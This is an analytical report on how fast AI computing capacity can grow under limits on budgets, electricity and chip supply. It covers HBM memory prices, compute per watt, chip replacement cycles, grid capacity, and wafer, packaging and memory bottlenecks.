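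The price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory placed beside the processor in an AI accelerator, rose less at first. Samsung and SK hynix, the two large Korean makers, raised 2026 prices for the HBM3E generation by close to 20%. Bernstein forecasts a much larger increase for HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, from $16.6 per gigabyte in mid-2026 to about $53 in 2027. A Rubin rack has more than 20 terabytes of HBM4, so this increase alone would add about $750,000 to a rack that Bernstein prices at $9.1 million.

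The extra spending on memory reflects larger quantities as well as higher prices. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory accounts for about $2 million of the cost of a $7.8 million Rubin rack, up 435% from the previous rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The new rack has three times as much CPU memory as a GB200 rack, and about $1 million worth of flash storage, where the older rack had almost none. These additions may make the system more useful, but a measure based on peak FLOP/s counts them only as a cost.

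So far Nvidia has absorbed part of the increase. It cannot easily raise the price of orders it has already agreed, according to 박's *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (2026). Nvidia reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.9% in the quarter to October 2026. It expects 71–72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). If prices and the mix of products stayed the same, each unit would cost about 14% more to make.

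Server prices will rise by more than 15% in many cases for systems shipped from early 2027, according to unnamed people cited in *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Times. 박 also reports that Nvidia plans to pass the higher costs on in the price of new orders, and expects its margin to recover to 72–73% in the fiscal year that runs through most of 2027.

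A 15% price rise would cancel about four months of progress at 1.49x a year, cutting growth in compute per dollar to 1.30x in the year it took effect. Bernstein's figures imply that memory and storage for a Rubin rack would have cost about $2.0 million at historical prices, instead of $3.2 million. At those lower prices, compute per dollar of data-center spending would have risen 1.97x from Blackwell to Rubin, or 1.45x a year. Higher memory and storage prices took about seven percentage points off yearly growth between the two generations.

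This effect is temporary unless memory prices keep climbing. If prices stayed high, compute per dollar would start from a lower level but could then grow at its earlier rate. If they fell back, it would grow faster for a while. Nvidia seems to be preparing for a long shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and production capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements.

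Nvidia can also put less memory in its systems. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that reducing memory capacity could cut the related costs of a Rubin rack by almost half. Peak performance per dollar would improve, since the processors would be the same. Buyers whose tasks need the missing memory would gain less than this improvement, or nothing.

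### Nesov's slowdown calculation

Nesov's calculation is about the largest training systems, whose cost has risen faster than the industry's total spending. The table lists the systems he compares, with his projections for 2028 and 2030.

| Year | System | 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, used for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
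| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Projection, if costs kept rising | not given | $770 billion |

Between the 2024 and 2026 systems, speed grew 3.55x a year and cost grew 2.35x a year. If both trends continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Writing in 2025, Nesov considered $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become far more capable and commercially valuable by 2030. So he assumed spending would stop growing at $140 billion per system.

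Six years of growth at 3.55x multiply compute about 2,000-fold. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 = 22.6 years,

or until around 2050. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x, it takes 19 years. That estimate's confidence interval gives anything from 15 to 25 years, and the 1.3x that Pilz and colleagues' data imply gives 29. None of these rates comes close to repeating the increase in a decade, which would require compute per dollar to more than double every year.

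The calculation has a small inconsistency. If cost grows 2.35x a year and compute per dollar grows 1.4x, speed should grow 3.3x a year, not 3.55x. The figures differ because Nesov measured speed growth from 2022 but cost growth only from 2024. If speed grew 3.3x a year from 2026 onward, a $140 billion system would reach about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2028. The six-year increase would then be about 1,650-fold, and repeating it would take 22 years, so the conclusion does not change.

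The $140 billion ceiling is a guess about what companies can afford, and 2026 budgets make it look less extreme than it did. Amazon plans more capital spending than that this year, though across many sites. At Bernstein's cost for Rubin, $140 billion would pay for a data center of about three gigawatts. But a higher ceiling would only postpone the slowdown. Raising it to $280 billion would allow one more doubling of compute, or about two years of growth at 1.4x a year.

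### If budgets keep growing slowly

Spending may never be completely flat. If budgets grow 5% a year after inflation and compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year, compute grows 1.05 × 1.4 = 1.47x a year. The table applies this calculation to Nesov's 2,000-fold increase. Its first row assumes a budget that stays flat in nominal dollars while prices rise 3% a year.

| Real budget growth | Compute growth at 1.4x per dollar | Years to 2,000-fold | Compute growth at 1.49x per dollar | Years to 2,000-fold |
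|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in cash, 3% inflation | 1.36x | 24.8 | 1.45x | 20.6 |
| 0% | 1.40x | 22.6 | 1.49x | 19.1 |
| 3% a year | 1.44x | 20.8 | 1.53x | 17.7 |
| 5% a year | 1.47x | 19.7 | 1.56x | 17.0 |
| 10% a year | 1.54x | 17.6 | 1.64x | 15.4 |

If spending grew with the economy, at about 3% a year, the wait would shorten by less than two years. Using 1.49x instead of 1.4x for compute per dollar makes a larger difference. Even if spending grew 10% a year in real terms, which would be fast for a mature industry, compute would grow at less than half of Nesov's 3.55x. After 17.6 years at that rate, the cost of a system would rise from $140 billion to $750 billion, close to the amount Nesov thought companies could not pay in 2030.

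## How fast would compute grow if electricity were the limit?

If the electricity available to AI stopped growing, compute would eventually grow as fast as compute per watt, about 1.34x to 1.4x a year. For the first few years it would probably grow more slowly, because new chips could get power only when operators switched off old ones. The supply of electricity to AI is still rising fast, and analysts disagree about how long that can continue.

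### How fast compute per watt has improved

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) compares the 16-bit speed per watt of accelerator chips alone and finds that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled every two years. The H100 delivers up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, and Meta's in-house MTIA chip up to 2.1 × 10¹². Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

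Pilz and colleagues' estimate of 1.34x a year covers whole systems. For each of 57 leading AI supercomputers, they divided peak 16-bit speed by the peak power its data center needed, including cooling. The 90% confidence interval is 1.25x to 1.43x, so the two estimates are compatible. Where owners had not reported a machine's power, the researchers calculated it from the number and type of chips, assuming that chips always take the same share of the computing equipment's power. These calculated figures would therefore miss savings in network switches or ordinary processors. The most efficient machines on the Top500 list of general supercomputers improved 1.31x a year between 2013 and 2023.

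The largest AI data centers provide another check on growth in compute per watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3x a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year). Together, these rates imply that compute per watt rose about 1.43x a year. This estimate is based on only a handful of sites and little more than two years of data.

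Blackwell improved on the H100's energy efficiency by less than either trend would predict. Colossus, built from H100-generation chips, draws 280 megawatts according to Epoch AI's list of supercomputers, so its 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s works out to 7.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt. A planned Oracle system with 131,072 of Nvidia's B200 chips, an early Blackwell model, would deliver 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s from 262 megawatts, or 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, about 1.6 times as much. Nvidia announced the two generations two years apart, so efficiency improved by about 1.25x a year. Epoch AI calculated the Oracle system's power from its chip count, so this comparison uses rated rather than measured power.

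Rubin seems to make up the difference. The broker Bernstein estimates that it delivers 2.1 times as much compute per gigawatt as Blackwell, which over 22 months is a gain of 1.5x a year. From the H100 to Rubin, compute per watt rises about 3.3-fold. Their first shipments are roughly four years apart, so the yearly rate is 1.35x. This is very close to the supercomputer trend, although it depends on Bernstein's estimate for Rubin.

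### Chip, IT and facility power

A data center's power can mean three things. Chip power is the maximum that the accelerators are rated to draw. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Facility power also includes cooling and the losses from converting electricity to the right voltage.

GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that facility power is typically around 1.3 times IT power. On these figures, a 100-megawatt facility has about 40 megawatts for GPUs, 37 for other IT equipment, and 23 for cooling and power conversion.

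Confusing these levels can cause large errors. Dividing a gigawatt by the H100's rated 700 watts gives 1.4 million chips. But if only 40% of the site's power reaches the accelerators, a gigawatt site can run about 570,000.

Reducing overhead would provide a one-time increase in compute from the same electricity supply. Overhead is measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, which would be 1 at a perfect site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. Moving from 1.4 to 1.2 would free enough power for 17% more computing equipment, equivalent to about six months of progress in chip efficiency. Pilz and colleagues estimate that improvements in PUE have added less than 5% a year, so nearly all past gains came from better chips.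 Long-run growth therefore depends on chips continuing to improve, which physical limits may eventually prevent.

### Replacing old chips

With a fixed power supply, installed compute grows only as fast as the average efficiency of all the chips in use. New chips that are 40% more efficient each year would raise installed compute by 40% in the first year only if operators replaced nearly everything they owned, including chips bought a few months earlier.

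Suppose the power used by AI has doubled every year, chips last exactly five years, and each year's new chips do 40% more computation per watt than the previous year's. When the power supply stops growing, the chips from each of the past five years use 3%, 6%, 13%, 26% and 52% of the power, from oldest to newest. In the first year, only the oldest chips retire. Their replacements are over five times as efficient but get just 3% of the power, so total compute rises by only about 5%.

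| Year of the power plateau | Growth if every chip retires at five years | Growth if a fifth of the fleet retires each year, whatever its age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 31% | 28% |
| 4 | 66% | 32% |
| 5 | 111% | 35% |
| All five years | 5.4x | 3.1x |

Growth then speeds up as operators retire the larger batches of chips bought later in the boom. In the fifth year, they replace more than half the fleet, measured by power, and compute more than doubles. Growth averages 40% a year over the five years, then falls back to 5% in the sixth. The cycle would keep repeating because chips bought around the same time are also replaced around the same time.

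Real chips retire at different ages because some fail early and some owners keep theirs longer. The last column shows the opposite extreme from a fixed retirement age, where a chip's age doesn't affect when it retires. The ages in the fleet gradually even out, and growth climbs toward 40% without the waves. In both cases, growth is well below 40% for the first two years.

Owners could avoid the slow start by scrapping chips early. Replacing the whole fleet in the first year would raise compute by 75%, since even last year's chips would be swapped for better ones. But it would cost about $700 billion, nearly as much as the four largest spenders plan to invest in total in 2026. The world's AI data centers had a facility capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which supports roughly 23 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server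 power.

It makes more sense to scrap only the older chips, and Bernstein's figures suggest a cutoff of about three and a half years. Refilling an existing site with Rubin racks costs about 68% as much as building a new site. But if the racks replace Blackwell chips, each unit of added compute costs about 30% more than at a new site, because the old chips' compute is lost. The two options cost the same per unit of added compute when the new chips provide about 3.2 times as much compute per watt as the old ones, which takes about three and a half years if compute per watt grows 40% a year. The calculation ignores the resale value of old chips and any upgrades to power and cooling.

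An owner who could not get more power would have a reason to replace chips even sooner, though this would again give only a one-time gain. If chip ages were evenly spread, replacing chips every three years instead of every five would yield about 30% more compute from the same power supply. After that adjustment, growth would still follow the 40% trend.

### How fast AI's power capacity has grown

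The 30 gigawatts is about equal to the peak electricity demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each type of chip sold by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result is the power needed to run every chip at full load at once, so actual consumption is lower. The estimate also depends heavily on the multiplier, which varies between sites. The 2.5 figure comes from a data center using Nvidia's GB200 servers.

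AI power capacity has roughly doubled every year, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An earlier series from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, shows a similar growth rate, though its capacity figures are lower. In its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, AI data centers grow from 4.3 gigawatts in 2023 to a projected 21 in 2025, or 2.2x a year. The IEA reports a much slower 50% rise in 2025, but it measures electricity consumed at AI-focused data centers, not the capacity needed for all the chips sold.

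Individual sites have grown even faster. The largest tracked AI data center in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI expects the largest one under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If that were the next record, growth in the size of the largest site would slow from 2.3x a year to about 1.7x. At the recent pace, the record would be around 3,600 megawatts by then.

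The slowdown may not happen, because Epoch AI counts only projects that have already started construction. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a bigger project that hasn't started yet could still prevent it. Reaching one gigawatt usually takes longer. The sites Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 took, or were projected to take, between one and 3.6 years from the first visible land clearing to the earliest evidence that facility power had passed one gigawatt.

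Those projections were somewhat optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass one gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. New Carlisle and xAI's Colossus 2 appear to have done so, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, with 824 megawatts of IT power, was at or near one gigawatt. Meta's Prometheus and a Microsoft site in Georgia ranked below Abilene and, with a PUE of 1.2, would have been just short of a gigawatt. Epoch AI has also moved the expected completion of Fairwater from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, although Microsoft may have changed its plans. These delays are of months, and some may not be real, because the estimates are uncertain.

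A bigger problem for the growth rate is how much electricity continued doubling would require. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI would need 30 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, 60 in 2027 and 480 in 2030. The newsletter ruima reports that the United States added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024 and China added 429. In 2030, AI alone would need as much new capacity as the two countries together added in 2024. In practice it would need more, because many of those additions were wind and solar plants, which run at full power only part of the time.

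### Can buyers pay for faster power?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on U.S. computing capacity. Whether it is the tightest limit in 2026 is a separate question from how quickly supply could grow if buyers offered to pay more.

The main reason to expect a slow response is the long wait for grid connections and equipment. Before a new power plant or data center can connect, the grid operator has to study its effects and decide whether the network needs upgrades. Works in Progress reports that the median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) reports that transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months. It also says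 that AEP Ohio, a utility, has stopped connecting new data centers because its grid cannot supply them.

Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky makes a similar case. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford expensive power too. They can install gas turbines at the site, as xAI did when it brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, or add solar panels and batteries. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but that doesn't prove the country can't build more, because demand had barely grown either.

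Waiting for power is much more expensive than paying extra for it. Doubling the price of power would raise the yearly cost of Bernstein's Rubin data center, including depreciation, by only 14%. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, puts the revenue of AI data centers at $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of power to avoid it.

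Developers are acting as if they agree. Cleanview found that a company that usually sells cruise ship engines is supplying a data center. One developer could not get enough conventional turbines and placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. Microsoft has signed deals for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site generation this year, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers chips and data centers. Google, which had been reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts.

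Higher bids for scarce gas turbines mostly determine who gets them first. Ship engines and aircraft companies do add to the total supply of generating equipment, but probably not enough to replace the main manufacturers for long. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* argues that shortages of transmission lines, transformers and gas turbines are unlikely to end completely within the next few years.

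Companies also plan much more on-site power than they are likely to build. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) counts 59 data centers with plans to generate their own electricity and a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. That is three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Local opposition and doubts about reliability have slowed some of the plans, and the IEA expects on-site gas to supply no more than about 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

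NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-center capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellations. SemiAnalysis rejects the claim that half of the year's capacity has been canceled. Both could be right, since a delayed project isn't canceled and still adds capacity later. Delaying half the projects by a year would reduce the growth rate much less than canceling them.

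#### Using the grid's spare capacity

Another way to get power sooner is to use the existing grid more fully. Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids would have room for another 76 gigawatts if new data centers partly shut down during peak hours, cutting their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That cut is equivalent to a complete shutdown for about 22 hours a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University report estimates that roughly 100 gigawatts could be added without new power plants or grid upgrades.

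This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that American supply is close to a hard limit. Even a third of that capacity would nearly double the world total from the end of 2025. But the estimate assumes that grid operators would trust data centers to reduce their load when asked, and that the spare capacity is where companies want to build. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. The gain would also happen only once, because after new data centers had used the spare capacity, further growth would need new plants and power lines.

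#### How the answer changes over time

Most of the disagreement is about how soon supply can respond. Levitt and Giuffre, writing for S&P Global, expect demand from American data centers to exceed what the grid can deliver. They expect that demand to be met anyway, with buyers paying a premium for power that arrives quickly or does not depend on the grid. The National Center for Energy Analytics expects that the US will need to produce 10–20% more gas, which it considers technically feasible. It sees institutions and regulation as the main obstacles.

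Over a year or two, supply depends mostly on equipment that companies have already ordered, plus spare grid capacity and unusual suppliers. Building new turbine factories and power plants takes longer, and investors have to believe that demand will last. A speaker on a podcast from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy points out that a data center can be built in less than a year, while power plants and transmission lines take years to build and decades to pay for. Lovins (2025) warns that uncertain forecasts of AI demand could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars in overbuilding. Utilities that share his concern will build less than today's prices alone would justify.

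### Compute growth with a rising power supply

Forecasts of AI's power capacity in 2030 vary widely, partly because they disagree about the starting point. T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* describes an August 2025 forecast that American AI capacity would rise from around 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. A tenfold rise in five years is 1.6x a year. But 5 gigawatts looks far too low next to Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 gigawatts for the world. If the United States had three-quarters of that, its share of supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' data, it would have started with about 22 gigawatts, and growth to 50 would be only 1.17x a year.

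The table shows several rates of supply growth multiplied by each of the two estimates of efficiency growth. The rates for the two American forecasts assume a start of 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and five years of growth to 2030. Ostrovsky's 100 gigawatts is what the United States could reach if the current trend continued. The 327 gigawatts is the upper end of a worldwide projection by the research organization RAND, which ITU cites. Its growth rate is calculated from Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts.

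| Power supply | Supply growth, yearly | Compute growth at 1.34x per watt | Compute growth at 1.4x per watt | Compute after five years, at 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.00x | 1.34x | 1.40x | 5.4x |
| 50 gigawatts in the US by 2030 | 1.17x | 1.57x | 1.64x | 12x |
| 100 gigawatts in the US by 2030 | 1.35x | 1.81x | 1.89x | 24x |
| 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 | 1.61x | 2.16x | 2.25x | 59x |
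| Doubling every year | 2.00x | 2.68x | 2.80x | 172x |

The rate of supply growth matters far more than the choice between 1.34x and 1.4x. Even under the low forecast, compute after five years would be more than twice what it would be if supply didn't grow. Supply seems very unlikely to double every year until 2030, given the amount of generation that would take, but it also seems very unlikely to stop growing. A reasonable range for compute growth over the next several years is therefore about 1.6x to 2.3x a year.

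These rates assume that supply has grown at a steady rate long enough for the mix of old and new chips to settle. After a sudden slowdown, compute would grow more slowly than this at first, for the same reason as under a fixed supply. If supply growth fell from 2x to 1.35x a year and a fifth of the fleet was retired each year, compute would grow about 1.7x in the first year instead of 1.89x.

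## How fast would compute grow if chip supply were the limit?

If buyers wanted more AI chips than factories could make, the compute added each year would grow as fast as the world's accelerator output. That output has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Part of the growth came from factory capacity switched over from other products, and rising orders funded most of the rest. Without those two sources, output would probably grow 1.5x to 1.8x a year by around 2030.

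### How fast output has grown

The 2.5x figure is Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the capacity sold each quarter. Its older figure of 3.3x a year since 2022 measures growth in the cumulative capacity of all chips sold, which is closer to installed compute than to chip output.

The cumulative figure includes the surge of 2023 and also leaves out chips sold before 2022. In Epoch AI's sales table, chips sold in 2022 total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia but goes back further, implies that chips equivalent to about 330,000 more H100s were already in use at the start of that year. The cumulative count therefore starts at less than half the true level, which makes later growth look faster than it was. The older series shows installed Nvidia compute growing 2.3x a year since 2019.

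For a chip-supply limit, the 2.5x is the right figure, because the limit applies to additions.

### More chips or better chips

Compute output can grow because factories make more chips or because each chip computes more. The sales table lists both units and H100-equivalents for each chip model, so we can separate the two. The comparison below uses only Nvidia and Google, since data for other makers begin in 2024.

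| Quarters compared | Growth in compute sold | From more chips | From compute per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.9x | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| Q3 2023 to Q3 2024 | 2.6x | 2.5x | 1.05x |

In 2023 Nvidia's customers switched from the A100 to the H100, which is about three times as fast. Over the following year they mostly bought more H100s. The first row is slightly too high because Google's data for late 2022 cover only two months of the quarter.

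The split also depends on prices. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish unit sales for each model, so Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips. If the estimated price is too high, the number of chips comes out too low.

A chip count also omits how much silicon each chip uses. Chipmakers cut processor dies from silicon wafers, and a wafer yields fewer dies if they are larger. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision but to use about 2.4 times the die area. Compute per unit of die area would then rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35x a year.

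If factories stopped expanding and AI's share of their production stayed the same, output would still grow by that 1.35x a year, almost the same rate as compute per watt. To reach 2.5x, the amount of silicon used for AI must also grow by 2.5 ÷ 1.35, or about 1.85x a year.

### Why past growth overstates the future rate

Chip factories expand much more slowly than 1.85x a year. Dean put the expansion of TSMC's most advanced production lines at about 15% a year. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, expects equipment sales to rise 23% in 2026, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*. AI chip production grew much faster than the factories because it started as a small part of their business.

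Dean estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2023, when some of those lines were running at about 70% of capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon accounted for about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. The estimates use different definitions, but AI's share clearly rose a lot.

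AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for wafers because wafers are a small part of what an AI chip costs. Processor dies made up only 13–14% of the four designers' component spending, according to Epoch AI. That spending was $52 billion in 2025, so the dies cost about $7 billion. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, so doubling the price of every processor die would have added less than 4% to their bill.

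But AI's share of wafers can't exceed 100%. Suppose AI chips used 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, wafer capacity grows 15% a year and compute per unit of chip area grows 1.35x a year. For compute output to keep growing 2.5x a year, AI's share would have to grow 1.61x a year (2.5 ÷ (1.35 × 1.15)).

| Year | AI's share of leading-edge wafers, if capacity grows 15% a year | If capacity grows 30% a year |
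|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 17% |
| 2027 | 31% | 24% |
| 2028 | 50% | 35% |
| 2029 | 81% | 49% |
| 2030 | more than 100% | 70% |

If leading-edge wafer capacity grew 15% a year, AI would need half of all wafers by 2028 and more than all of them by 2030. AI chips could not take all of them, because AI data centers also need ordinary processors and network chips from the same production lines. Even if capacity grew twice as fast, AI would need the entire supply by 2031. Once AI's share of wafers stopped rising, compute output would grow 1.15 × 1.35 = 1.55x a year, or about 1.75x with the faster expansion.

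Rising orders also paid for the new capacity. The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Suppliers could build new production lines knowing that customers would buy what they made, and some customers have reportedly offered to finance the lines. If total spending on AI chips leveled off, projects already under way would still raise output for a while, but suppliers would have less reason to start new ones.

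### The steps in making an AI chip

Making an accelerator takes four scarce inputs: EUV machines to print the processor's smallest features, foundry capacity to turn wafers into finished dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging capacity to join the dies and the memory. A shortage of any one limits accelerator output, so the lowest-ceiling rule also applies within the supply chain.

| Input | Who makes it | AI's share in 2025 | Expansion |
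|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 20–25% of EUV exposures | ASML plans about 30% more production capacity in 2027 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, about 90% | about 12% | about 15% a year, on Dean's 2025 estimate |
| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | more than 90% | about 1.9x in 2025 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | more than 90% by value | market value up 1.9x in 2025 |

The wafer, packaging and HBM shares are Epoch AI estimates that cover only the four large US designers, so AI's total shares are somewhat higher. The EUV share comes from Enverus, an energy analytics company.

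#### EUV machines

EUV lithography uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Processor and memory makers both use them, so a shortage can hold back both processors and HBM. Memory makers' use of EUV is probably why AI's share of EUV exposures is higher than its share of processor wafers.

In mid-2026 ASML announced plans to raise production capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, according to Capital Regime Intelligence. Each year's deliveries add to chipmakers' existing machines, so the world's EUV capacity won't necessarily grow 30%. If deliveries normally equaled 15% of the fleet, a 30% increase in deliveries would raise the fleet's annual growth from 15% to 19.5%.

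EUV supply therefore affects compute slowly, because machines accumulate in factories and the chips they make accumulate in data centers. If ASML delivered the same number of machines every year and chipmakers retired none, the fleet would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. In the example above, the fleet's growth would fall from 15% in the first year to about 9% in the fifth. Chip output would grow at roughly the same rate as the fleet if AI's share and the number of exposures per wafer didn't change.

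Chipmakers also need clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, considers them the biggest bottleneck in the near term, according to Longport. He expects clean rooms to remain a constraint in 2028–2030, but thinks the limit may eventually shift to equipment, especially EUV machines.

#### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors on versions of its 5-nanometer process, while Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 use the newer 3-nanometer process. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.2–3.5 million wafers on these leading-edge processes for chips produced in 2025. Even when a factory has room to make extra wafers, the accelerators made from them ship about 16 weeks after fabrication.

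When factories are full, adding wafer capacity through a major upgrade takes about two years, provided TSMC can get machines and clean-room space. Even so, wafers limited AI chip production less than packaging or memory did in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for existing capacity without waiting for new factories.

Nvidia's Rubin moves to the 3-nanometer process, where it competes for wafers with other new AI chips and with phone and PC processors. Epoch AI expects advanced wafer capacity to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

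#### Advanced packaging

A processor die needs very short connections to its memory, packed more densely than ordinary packaging allows. TSMC's CoWoS process provides them by placing the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI show how quickly it grew:

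| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year, at midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |

According to Dean, TSMC had announced plans to expand by only about 1.6x a year through 2026, so it probably exceeded its plan in 2025, though the ranges allow for growth anywhere from 1.6x to 2.1x.

This makes packaging the fastest of the four steps to expand. Its growth is also easy to connect to AI chip output, because few other products use CoWoS. If packaging capacity rises 1.9x and each unit of silicon computes 1.35x as much, packaging plants can turn out about 2.5x as much compute. That matches the recent growth in chip sales, though this may be partly coincidence.

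AI already uses almost all of this capacity, so diverting more of it from other products can no longer add much AI compute. The four designers' share was still about 80–85% after the 2025 expansion, according to Epoch AI's component explorer.

#### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. They have to make and stack the memory dies before packaging begins, at least eight weeks before the finished chip ships. Taller stacks are harder to make, so more of them fail at first, which wastes some of the added capacity.

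Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. The four US designers used nearly all the HBM supply in the second half of the year, and all three HBM makers had effectively sold out. Micron estimated that the total HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but this growth includes price changes, so the amount of memory may have grown more slowly.

US designers' share of HBM has risen partly because China can buy less of it. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion worth of HBM to China in December 2024 alone, before new American export rules cut off most sales. The rules left more memory for American designers but did not increase the world's supply, and they made AI chips harder to produce in China.

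If HBM is scarce, the growth of compute depends on how fast the memory supply grows and how fast compute per gigabyte grows. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. If the B300 is about 2.5 times as fast, it provides only 1.2 times as much compute per gigabyte. Over a longer period, the trends in speed and memory size that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips imply that compute per gigabyte grows about 1.3x a year. According to Dean, SK Hynix projected in early 2025 that demand for HBM would grow about 1.6x a year. If supply grew at that rate, compute could grow about 2.1x a year, or faster if designers put less memory beside each processor.

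Epoch AI expects HBM to stay scarce through 2027, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix sells memory, so it has a reason to encourage customers to sign long contracts, but its forecast also fits the time needed to build new production lines. Until those lines open, memory makers can shift some production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. That shift is a one-time boost, like AI's rising share of processor wafers, and it leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

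### Which step is slowest?

HBM looks like the slowest step over the next two years, partly because its makers are short of clean-room space. Enverus instead names packaging as the main near-term bottleneck. The 2025 data better support memory as the bottleneck, since CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled and the four designers' share of it fell, while their share of HBM kept rising. Packaging could become the bottleneck again if memory makers expand faster than expected or if new chips need harder packaging.

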